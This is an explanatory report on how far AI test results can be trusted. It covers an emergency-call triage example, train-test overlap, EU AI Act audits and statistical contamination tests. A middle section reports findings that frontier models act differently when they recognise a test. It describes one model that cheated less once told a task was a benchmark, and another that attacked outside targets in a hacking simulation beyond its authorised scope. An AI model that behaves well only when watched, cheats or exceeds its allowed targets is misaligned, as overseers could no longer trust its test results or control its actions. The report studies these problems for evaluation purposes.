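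| Subgroup results | Interpreted calls: 2 of 100 missed; upper bound 6 per cent | Duty to give accuracy for the groups the tool is meant for; sizes and bounds are good practice |
| Known failures | The 12 missed calls, and anything they have in common | Duty to describe limitations and foreseeable risks; individual cases are good practice |
| Every use of the test set | One run, on 3 March | Duty to keep test logs and signed reports; a complete count is good practice |
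| Conditions that void the result | A new version, a new region, or many more interpreted calls | Duty to tell users about known circumstances that may affect accuracy; saying when the claim lapses is good practice |

The outcome of the triage example depended on the three entries that are purely or mostly good practice (the fingerprint, the separation evidence and the uncertainty). A provider could fulfil every express duty in the table by reporting "98.8 per cent accurate overall, 98 per cent for interpreted calls", and readers would not learn that the overall figure barely passes or that the figure for interpreted calls is very weak evidence.

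Recent tests of general-purpose models show why the version comes first. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The variants shared an underlying model and differed only in their safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the external filters rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra refused these requests therefore depended on the variant tested.

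Sometimes the tester doesn't know which model answered. In Anthropic's coding tool, when Claude Fable 5 judged a request too risky, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators had to search the logs to tell the two models' answers apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, handles this better. It covers two products that share one model but have different safeguards, and it states which product each test used.

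A safety case must also report the settings used in testing. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", as Fortune (2026) reported. Effort is a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. If the triage developer tried five settings on the test set and reported only the best score, the repeated testing would inflate that score. The score might also come from a setting that the ambulance service would never use, because it takes too long to answer when somebody has stopped breathing.

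Test reports also need a history of corrections, because few of the items in the table would be of much use if the provider could replace them without notice. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after publishing its system card, OpenAI used the card's change log to announce that it had revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfigured test. Anyone who had copied the first figures into a safety case could then find out that they were wrong.

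### When the calls change

The top claim could still be false even if everything in the table is in order and the test set is completely separate, because the upper bound applies only to calls like the ones in the test.

Suppose the tool's true miss rate is 1 per cent on a clear line and 5 per cent on a bad one. In the test, 5 per cent of calls had a bad line, so the overall rate was 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.2 per cent. A mountain rescue region then buys the tool, and 30 per cent of its calls have a bad line. The rate there is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.2 per cent. The tool now exceeds the limit, although it hasn't changed and no test data leaked.

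The developer can turn this into a condition in the safety case. At these rates, at most a quarter of the calls can have a bad line, and the ambulance service can count those calls. In practice, the developer would have to set the condition well below a quarter because it knows the two miss rates only roughly. The upper bound is already 1.9 per cent, which leaves almost no room for harder calls.

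Changes that the tool itself causes are harder to count, because the test recordings were made before it was introduced. Call handlers then asked every question on their list. Once they trust the tool, they may stop asking questions as soon as it gives its answer, or leave out questions that it relies on. A trial in which handlers see the tool's answers could show whether this happens.

Comparisons with people can also go out of date, so a safety case that claims a system is "at least as safe as a human" needs to give the date of the human figures. Kalra and Paddock point out that deaths on American roads fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars improved. A system exactly as safe as the average driver of 1994 would have been nearly 60 per cent more deadly than the average driver of 2013.

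### When the metric misses the harm

A tool that flagged every call as life-threatening would miss none of the 1,000, and the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.3 per cent, far lower than the real tool's. As with the chest-scan tool, the safety case therefore needs a second claim, about false alarms, tested on calls that were not life-threatening.

The test also doesn't measure how long the tool takes. If the tool recognises a cardiac arrest after four minutes, the test counts this as a success, although the patient may already be dead. The developer could fix this by counting only arrests recognised within a set time, such as 60 seconds.

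Labelling errors can also distort the miss rate, and they are harder to notice. The example assumed that hospital records identified the life-threatening calls. Using the call handlers' own decisions would be cheaper, but the test would then count only the emergencies that the handlers recognised. Suppose there were 1,100 life-threatening calls and the handlers overlooked 100 of them. The tool misses 12 of the 1,000 they recognised and, because the overlooked calls are hard for it too, 60 of the other 100. Its true miss rate is then 72 in 1,100, or 6.5 per cent, but the measured rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 per cent. A larger test set labelled the same way would make the developer more confident in the measured rate without correcting it.

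A statistician is unlikely to find any of these faults, because the calculations are correct. A paramedic might find them in an afternoon.

### When the model recognises the test

A simple triage tool behaves the same in a test as in use because it cannot distinguish the two. The most capable general-purpose models often can, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise, even if all the test items are new.

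After its models went beyond a test and caused a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would stray outside its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and the next model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0 per cent.

But the system card also includes outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500, which puts the upper bound on the rate at about 1.3 per cent. Astra therefore had a 12 per cent failure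 rate on one test despite a clean score on another test of much the same thing.

The institute was also unsure how to interpret its own result. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes for good reasons. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified the targets as fake, the 12 per cent figure exaggerates the danger. But the institute noted that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before real incidents, so Astra may also attack real targets that it mistakes for fake ones.

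Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. OpenAI itself writes that results from tests where a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored can be treated "similarly to contaminated evals". The comparison seems right, because in both cases the test is no longer a sample of ordinary use.

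One response is to discard the runs in which a model shows awareness of being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or higher, against 73 for its predecessor. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, against 2.8 per cent for its predecessor. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer ratings of 3, so expressed awareness does not explain the improvement. Awareness that the models did not express could still explain it, and the same system card reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

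Researchers can also change what the model believes about whether it is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But a safety case that reported only the 7 per cent would give a cheating rate almost five times lower than the rate without the added line, and the model may have recognised the test even without that line.

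Anthropic looks for signs that a model is aware of being tested, both in its internals and in what it writes. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that this awareness had affected a choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's report gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43 per cent figure can't correct the audit's results for that effect.

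It isn't obvious whether a model's awareness of being tested will make its results look better or worse. In research on models' reasoning about tests, OpenAI points out that a model may realise that it is in an alignment test and still guess wrongly what the test rewards. It might conclude that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones, and so look worse than it is.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. For these models, the report on test performance therefore also needs to state how often the model showed that it recognised the test, and how much its behaviour changed when the testers varied the clues. No law expressly requires either. A developer that has not measured the change in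 behaviour should not base a claim about safe behaviour mainly on a clean score. It can add evidence from monitoring real use, where the model has less reason to think it is being tested, although by then customers already have the product.

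## What auditors may inspect and how they trace data records

The developer of the emergency-call tool can write in its safety case that it searched the training data for copies of the test calls and found none. Checking this requires comparing the two sets of calls, and the AI Act gives very few outsiders the right to obtain them before a system goes on sale.

### Who assesses which system

Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment. AESIA (2025) sets out the original article in its guide to the procedure, and the text from the Council of the EU (2026) contains the July 2026 amendments. Together they give this picture:

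| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems outside biometrics, such as the recruitment and emergency-call tools | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body |
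| Systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment | A notified body acting for the Commission |

If a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

Under Annex VI, a provider that assesses itself verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and verifies that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. None of these steps expressly requires the provider to re-examine the data, so a provider that overlooked a leak when writing the documentation will probably miss it again during the self-assessment.

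Only the standard on quality management is finished. If the others are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has not issued common specifications, biometric providers will need a notified body to assess their systems. Once the standards are available, providers that apply them can go back to assessing their own systems. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas, but it has to consider whether there are enough notified bodies.

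Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that, for regulated products, the Act relies too heavily on procedures designed for other risks. They work for Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names. An AI product is classed as high-risk through product law only if that law already requires a third-party assessment, and legislators mostly wrote those requirements without AI in mind.

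### Annex VII, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell a system that compares faces in a stadium crowd with a list of banned fans. It has not applied harmonised standards, so it needs a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure:

1. The company applies to a notified body of its choice. It submits its technical documentation and quality management records, and declares that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere.
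2. The notified body assesses the quality management system (point 3).
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate by remote connection (point 4.3).
4. It may demand more evidence or further tests. If the company's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself (point 4.4).
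5. It may ask for access to the model, including its parameters, but only if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It has to give reasons, and the law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies (point 4.5).
6. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the company has to retrain the system before it applies again (point 4.6).
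7. It assesses later changes that could affect compliance (point 4.7), and carries out periodic audits in which it may test the system again (point 5).

This order suits a search for leaked test items, because the notified body can compare the training and test data at step 3 without using the model. Other methods estimate from a model's behaviour whether it has seen certain items. Running the finished system and reading its answers ought to count as a test under step 4, since any test involves using the system, but methods that need the parameters have to wait for step 5.

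A leak may be fairly easy to fix. If 100 test faces also appear in the training data, the training data may be good and only the test result unreliable. The company could then run a new test on other faces instead of retraining the model.

Notified bodies that assess regulated products have the same access to data and models, and since July 2026 they also have to assess the quality management system. BSI (2026), a certification company with an interest in the matter, pointed out that under the draft amendments, the checks on bodies already approved under product laws covered independence and competence in general, but not the duty in point 4.4 to carry out tests. The final text still refers only to those general checks, so a body with long experience of assessing lifts may have to learn how to search for duplicate records. However, these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act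 within 18 months, or by about the end of January 2028.

### After the sale

Market surveillance authorities have similar rights for every high-risk system, including those the provider assessed itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the provider must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and necessary. The authorities can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient. Under the EU's general rules on product safety checks, they can also buy a product under a cover identity and test it, which stops a provider from preparing a special version for the inspector.

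If the product contains somebody else's language model, the provider has no training data for that model to hand over. Under the amended Article 75, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the authority can then send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. Annex VII contains no such route for a notified body, which can therefore find out less about the underlying model before sale than the authority can afterwards.

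Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents through the market surveillance authority. This could matter for the recruitment tool, because an equality body is more likely than a product inspector to hear from rejected applicants.

These rights are only useful if the provider has kept its test data, which the Act doesn't require, and someone has time to inspect it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff in July 2026.

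### An audit of the records

Suppose an official investigates the recruitment company after a complaint. The company says that it locked away 1,500 test applications on 1 February, finished training on 20 February and ran its only test on 3 March.

The official starts with the test file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. If the company lodged the hash with an outside time-stamping service on 1 February, and the file it hands over produces the same hash, the file has not changed since then. A hash kept only in the company's own records would be much weaker evidence, because the company could have replaced both the file and the hash.

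The fingerprint doesn't show that the company kept the file out of training. A company could train on 1,500 applications, then fingerprint them and lock them away, and the fingerprint would still match.

The official next checks the access log, which shows that nobody opened the locked file until 3 March. But the applications in the file were copied from the company's recruitment database, and the log doesn't cover access to the originals. The official therefore also needs the database's log and the record of which applications the training program read.

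That record is part of the data's lineage, the account of where each record came from and what the company did to it. Ideally, the lineage lists every training file with its source, date and fingerprint. The official can draw 50 training records at random and trace each to its listed source. If 2 per cent of the records came from unlisted sources, a sample of 50 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance. The official can also take test applications and look for their sources in the training list.

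Records made by other companies are useful because the provider can't easily edit them. If the training list accounts for 600 hours of rented computing and the invoice is for 900, the provider has to explain the other 300. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as a crashed run, or it may come from a training run that nobody listed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) warn in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that a record can be impossible to forge and still be incomplete. They describe a register of 3,413 public web addresses that a program had visited and fingerprinted. The register's operator had to exclude 82 addresses because the program might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, it had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprints were valid only for the part of each page that the program had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every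 important record to state whether the reading finished, what population it covered and what the operator left out. For a training list, the statement might be "all files used from the first run to the final version, except the supplier's base model". The official would know from the exception where to look next.

### Comparing the two sets

With both sets in hand, the official can look for copies in three ways:

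| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Typical false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Identical records | A copy with one changed comma | Two blank forms |
| Overlapping word sequences | Copied passages | Paraphrases and translations | Stock phrases |
| Similarity of meaning | Paraphrases | Copies that the comparison program misjudges | Different people with similar careers |

For exact matches, comparing the fingerprints of individual records is enough, and the official doesn't have to read them.

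For the second method, a program cuts each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. A sentence of 11 words contains seven such sequences. Take this sentence from a test application:

- "I managed a team of twelve nurses on a busy ward."

The training data contain two other letters by the same nurse:

- "I managed a team of twelve nurses at a large hospital."
- "I was in charge of 12 nursing staff on a hectic ward."

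The first shares three of the seven sequences (43 per cent), and the second shares none, although it describes the same job. But "I am writing to apply for the position of senior accountant" and "I am writing to apply for the position of warehouse manager" share five of seven sequences (71 per cent), even though two people may have written them independently. No cut-off in this example separates the real copies from the false match.

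Longer sequences produce fewer false matches but miss more edited copies. The third method uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The official can then find the closest training record for every test application. This would probably catch the nurse's paraphrase, but it would also pair her with other nurses who manage wards, so someone has to check the pairs.

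Suppose the official uses a program to flag every test application that shares a 13-word sequence with a training application, and it flags 240 of the 1,500. The official reads 60 of these at random and finds 15 real copies, which suggests about 60 in all. The official then compares 200 of the 1,260 unflagged applications with the training application closest in meaning to each, and finds four paraphrases, which suggests about 25 more. The estimated overlap is 85 applications, or 5.7 per cent. With only four paraphrases found, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the number the program missed is about 57, so the true overlap could easily be larger.

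The tool got 222 of the 240 flagged applications right (92.5 per cent) and 1,008 of the rest (80 per cent), or 82 per cent overall. The flagged applications therefore raise the overall figure by two points, but memorisation may not be the reason. About 180 of them are false matches, and letters full of stock phrases may be easier to judge. The official should check the tool's accuracy on those false matches. If it is also above 90 per cent, memorisation explains little of the gap between the flagged applications and the rest.

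This comparison involves 10.5 million pairs, which a laptop can handle. Developers of large language models have to search trillions of words, so they take shortcuts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes removing spaces and symbols, picking three random 50-character strings from each test question, and searching the training data for them. If the training data contained half of a long question word for word, all three strings would miss that half about one time in eight. The report acknowledges that the method misses some copies and produces false matches.

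Paraphrased test questions are a serious gap in checks for overlap between training and test data. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. The model matched GPT-4's scores on several benchmarks, and a standard search for word sequences did not detect the overlap. A developer that reports "no overlap" should therefore say which method it used.

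### Proving what a model was trained on

Every comparison depends on the provider handing over all the training data. The provider's list of that data may be incomplete because an engineer forgot an early run, because a contractor supplied examples without saying where they came from, or because another model that had been exposed to the test generated some of the data. A dishonest provider could also remove the test items from the list.

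Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud (2023) proposed a stronger check in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and gives them to the auditor, along with the training program, the data in the order it was used, and the random numbers the developer committed to in advance. The auditor picks some intervals, retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next on the listed data, and checks that the result nearly matches the saved checkpoint. If the developer had secretly added other data, the result should differ.

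They also found a check that takes less computation than repeating the training. For a short time after training on an item, a model does unusually well on it, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data listed just before it. If it doesn't, the developer probably used different data. In their experiments, the checks caught all the known attacks on earlier proofs of this kind. But a model can do well on the listed data even if the developer mixed in a few unlisted items, so an auditor looking for leaked test items still depends largely on repeating the training.

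A test set is small, so a developer can easily hide it in the training data. Suppose training has 1,000 intervals and the developer put test items in ten of them. An auditor who repeats 50 random intervals, using 5 per cent of the original computation, has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to repeat about 26 per cent of the training. If all the items are in one interval, the chance of repeating it is equal to the share of training repeated.

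An auditor who checks the right interval may still miss a few test items. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies, and the items' effect could be too small to stand out from them. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh (2024) showed in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* how to get exactly the same result on three types of chip. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, far fewer than the leading language models have.

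In principle, a developer could avoid showing the auditor any data by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing its inputs. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

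For large models, these proofs are therefore still mostly a research topic. But many high-risk systems are small. If the recruitment tool takes an hour to train, an official can repeat the whole run on the 7,000 listed applications and check whether it produces the same model. The company only has to save its program, settings and random numbers, and use the same kind of chip. Standards bodies could reasonably recommend this now.

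Even a perfect proof would only establish which data went into the run. The official would still have to search those data for paraphrases, and the proof would not show whether engineers had adjusted the tool after seeing its test scores.

### What language-model developers disclose

Andy Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined the practices of 30 developers. Only nine let the public find out how much of a test had been in the training data. Four had released their training data, so anyone could search it, and five had published overlap figures with their method. Three more supplied information after the researchers contacted them.

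Those counts are two years old, but more recent work doesn't suggest that outsiders now see much more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that even evaluators whom companies invite receive limited and often unverifiable information. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary of sources can't show whether the training data included a particular test question.

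Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish overlap figures, or the training data, whenever they report results on a public test. This is a modest request, since developers already have the data. But the figures would be hard to compare because developers could measure overlap differently. For the same data, a developer that counts shared sequences of 13 words could report 3 per cent overlap, while one that uses a similarity search could report 10 per cent. Readers without access to the data would also have to trust the developer's search.

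### Access to frontier models

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that an outside evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into levels:

- AL1: the evaluator can put questions to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how the developer made it. This might suit a minor update.
- AL2: the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each word, and receives substantial information. This might suit a large jump in capability.
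- AL3: the evaluator has full access, including the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information. This might suit a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

They believe these levels match what the EU's Code of Practice calls "appropriate" access, though the Code doesn't define the term. For detecting leakage, access to information about the training data matters more than access to the model, because an auditor who can inspect every parameter but has no list of the training data can't search for overlap with the test set.

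Auditors have often had little time. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That might be enough time to check a finished overlap report, but probably not to run a new search of a very large data set.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) focus on how much confidence an audit gives, and propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor uses more confidential information and trusts the company's statements less. An auditor could rule out significant deception, such as a doctored training list, only at the fourth level. The researchers acknowledge that the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. Several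 contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits, but the proposal is more credible because it is open about what audits can't yet do.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes and records of computing use, and to interview staff, to the extent that the audit's scope and level of assurance require. Interviews could help auditors investigate leakage, because an engineer who searched the training data may mention a run that is missing from the list.

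They also want audit findings to expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. For example, an overlap report would expire when the developer trained the model on new data.

### Trade secrets and personal data

Training data can be among a company's most valuable secrets, and an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, such as confidentiality agreements, reading rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything the auditor opens. Officials under the AI Act also have a legal duty of confidentiality.

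A cautious provider may offer a sample of each data set instead, but sampling both sets is a poor way to detect overlap between them. Suppose 30 of the 1,500 test applications each have one copy in the training data, and the auditor gets a random tenth of each set. The chance that both members of a given pair are sampled is 1 in 100, so the auditor has only a 26 per cent chance of seeing even one of the 30 pairs. With a tenth of the test set and all the training data, the chance is 96 per cent. An auditor who has to compromise should therefore insist on the full training set and accept a sample of the test items.

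Alternatively, the company can run the search on its own computers, using a program the auditor writes. The auditor then receives only the number of matches and the matching passages. Because the company could run the program on a doctored copy of the data, the auditor should check the files against fingerprints lodged earlier. The auditor can also add a few known training records to the list of test items to check that the search reports them. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, could run the program without either side seeing the other's data. Charnock and colleagues consider such tools promising but too slow and awkward for reliable use at scale.

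Two provisions of the Act conflict over access to sensitive personal data. Annex VII gives notified bodies full access to the data sets, but if a provider uses sensitive data to detect bias, Article 4a forbids it from letting "other parties" access that data. The Act doesn't specify which provision prevails. For an overlap search, the provider can usually avoid the conflict by removing the column that records disability, which the search doesn't need. To check accuracy for disabled applicants, the auditor could again send a program and receive only the totals.

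### Who pays the auditor

A notified body must be independent of the providers it assesses and may not sell them consultancy services, according to the European Commission's *Article 31* page. But the provider chooses the notified body and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for leaving assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. A body known for thorough overlap searches could lose customers to one that only reads the summary. A company may not apply to two bodies at once, but it can still choose the more lenient one at the start.

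The July 2026 amendments contain a better model for the few systems under AI Office supervision that need an outside assessment. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission assigns the work and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar protections for audits of frontier models, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying for audits.

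Most providers of stand-alone systems will have no outside auditor before the sale, so the independence of their own staff matters more. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. The team can see confidential data with less risk of a leak to competitors, although it still works for the company. The proposal is for the largest developers, but a recruitment company could adopt a simple version by having someone outside the product team run the overlap search.

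Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, review by a second team in the same chain of command gets 1, and review by an outside firm paid by the company gets 2. A grade of 3 requires an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone else and has enforceable rights of access. They grade evidence on the same scale, according to who could have altered it. Logs that the provider controls get 1, and records with a fingerprint stored outside the company get 2.

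They also grade how much the auditor's tools differ from the system under audit, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an official uses nine AI models to check whether pairs of applications are paraphrases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the nine count as only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent models. Having a person read a sample of the pairs would add more information than a tenth model.

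An audit gets the lowest of its three grades. This may be too harsh, since an independent official can do a lot with imperfect logs, but it shows which part most needs improvement. A market surveillance authority scores 3 for independence, but if it relies on access logs that the recruitment company could have edited, the audit scores no higher than 1. Sending in a second authority wouldn't raise that score. If the company lodged fingerprints of the logs with an outside service as it created them, the evidence grade would rise to 2 at very little cost.

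## Statistical tests for whether a model has seen the test data

The emergency-call tool may run on a language model whose supplier discloses nothing about its training data, and a notified body cannot compel the supplier to disclose it. An auditor can still run the model on the test items and look for signs that it was trained on them.

Most methods use the probabilities that a language model calculates. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training text, so a text from the training data tends to get a higher probability than it would if the model had not been trained on it. That second probability is hard to work out because the auditor has only the one model.

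| Method | Access the auditor needs | Preparation before the test is public | Can the auditor calculate the false-alarm rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities | None | Usually not |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities | Unseen items of the same kind | Only if they really are of the same kind |
| Two wordings and a coin | Token probabilities | A secret second wording of each item | Yes |
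| Order test | Token probabilities | A random order | Yes, if the order was random |
| Canary string | Text answers | A random marker | Yes, and it is close to zero for a long marker |
| Watermark | The likeliest next token at each point | Rewording with a secret key | Yes |
| Fresh twin test | Text answers | None | Only if both tests are equally hard |

A false alarm here means concluding that a model saw the items when it did not.

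### Membership inference

Membership inference estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. The simplest version classifies an item as training data if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. Predictable texts get high probabilities even when the model hasn't seen them, so other versions compare the probability with the one from a second model, with how far a compression program can shrink the text, or with the probabilities of slightly altered copies. Another method, Min-k%, uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will contain a few very unlikely ones.

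Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five membership inference methods on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a public training set. They took training items and unseen items from the same sources and measured how often each method ranked a training item as more likely to be training data than an unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and no method scored above 0.6 except on computer code.

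Duan and colleagues found a likely reason why earlier studies had reported much better results. On Wikipedia articles, the best method scored 0.58 with the largest model. When they replaced the unseen articles with ones written more than three years after the training articles, the same method scored 0.80. Newer articles mention people and events that older text could not contain, so the method was mostly separating old text from new. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports the same problem with Min-k%.

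Large language models usually go through their training data only about once, so a single item has little detectable effect on the model. Unseen text also usually shares some wording with the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles appeared there. The methods did better on models that had gone through their data several times, so they may work better on a small hiring tool than on a large language model.

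Even a method that beats guessing may be of little use for identifying individual items. Suppose 30 of the recruitment company's 1,500 test applications leaked, and a method detects 30 per cent of leaked items with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It flags nine leaked applications and about 74 clean ones. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommended judging these methods by how many training items they detect at very low false-alarm rates, such as 0.1 per cent, and found that most did poorly. The paper's own method, LiRA, detected ten times as many, but it requires someone to train reference models for the comparison.

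*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that LiRA easily beats guessing on pre-trained large language models. The near-chance results therefore don't prove that training leaves no trace. But to use LiRA, an outside auditor would have to train many reference models on similar data, which takes a lot of compute, and would need to know what data count as similar.

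### Dataset inference

An auditor usually wants to know whether a model has seen a whole test set, which is easier to determine than whether it has seen a single item. If exposure raises an item's score by a tenth of the normal spread between items, one item provides almost no evidence. But the average scores of 1,000 exposed items and 1,000 unseen ones would typically differ by about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 80.

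In dataset inference, the auditor calculates several membership scores for each item in the suspect set and in a set of items the model has not seen. The auditor uses part of both sets to learn which combination of scores separates them best, then compares the remaining items on that combination. This gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model had seen neither set. The p-value is valid only if the two sets are otherwise alike.

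*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluated dataset inference and two related methods on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. One trial used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers disclose its training data. Dataset inference correctly flagged the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It also wrongly flagged the training questions of a general-knowledge test and a reading test, which were not in the model's training data. This was probably because each test's own test questions served as the unseen set, and they differed slightly from its training questions.

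The three methods gave 12, 13 and 9 correct results out of 18 in that trial. An auditor who ignored the model and always answered "not exposed" would have got 15 right.

In the tests on seven medical models, dataset inference raised no false alarms on the held-out questions, but it failed to detect a set of medical exam questions that all seven had trained on.

The other two methods try to avoid the need for a matching unseen set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating one. A small model learns from half of the suspect texts and writes new endings for the other half. A calibration step then corrects for differences between real and artificial endings. Zarzecki and colleagues got 12 of 32 results right when the small model had 2,000 documents to learn from. They got 23 right when it was trained on nearly the full collections, so the method works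 better with far more text than most test sets contain.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes CoDeC, which measures whether a model becomes more confident about an item after reading other items from the same set. These examples usually raise its confidence on unfamiliar data but may not on familiar data. The score is the share of items on which the examples lower the model's confidence. In the trials by Zarzecki and colleagues, CoDeC separated broad types of source but gave nearly the same score to the training and held-out halves of one collection, which an auditor needs to tell apart.

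### The unknown false-alarm rate

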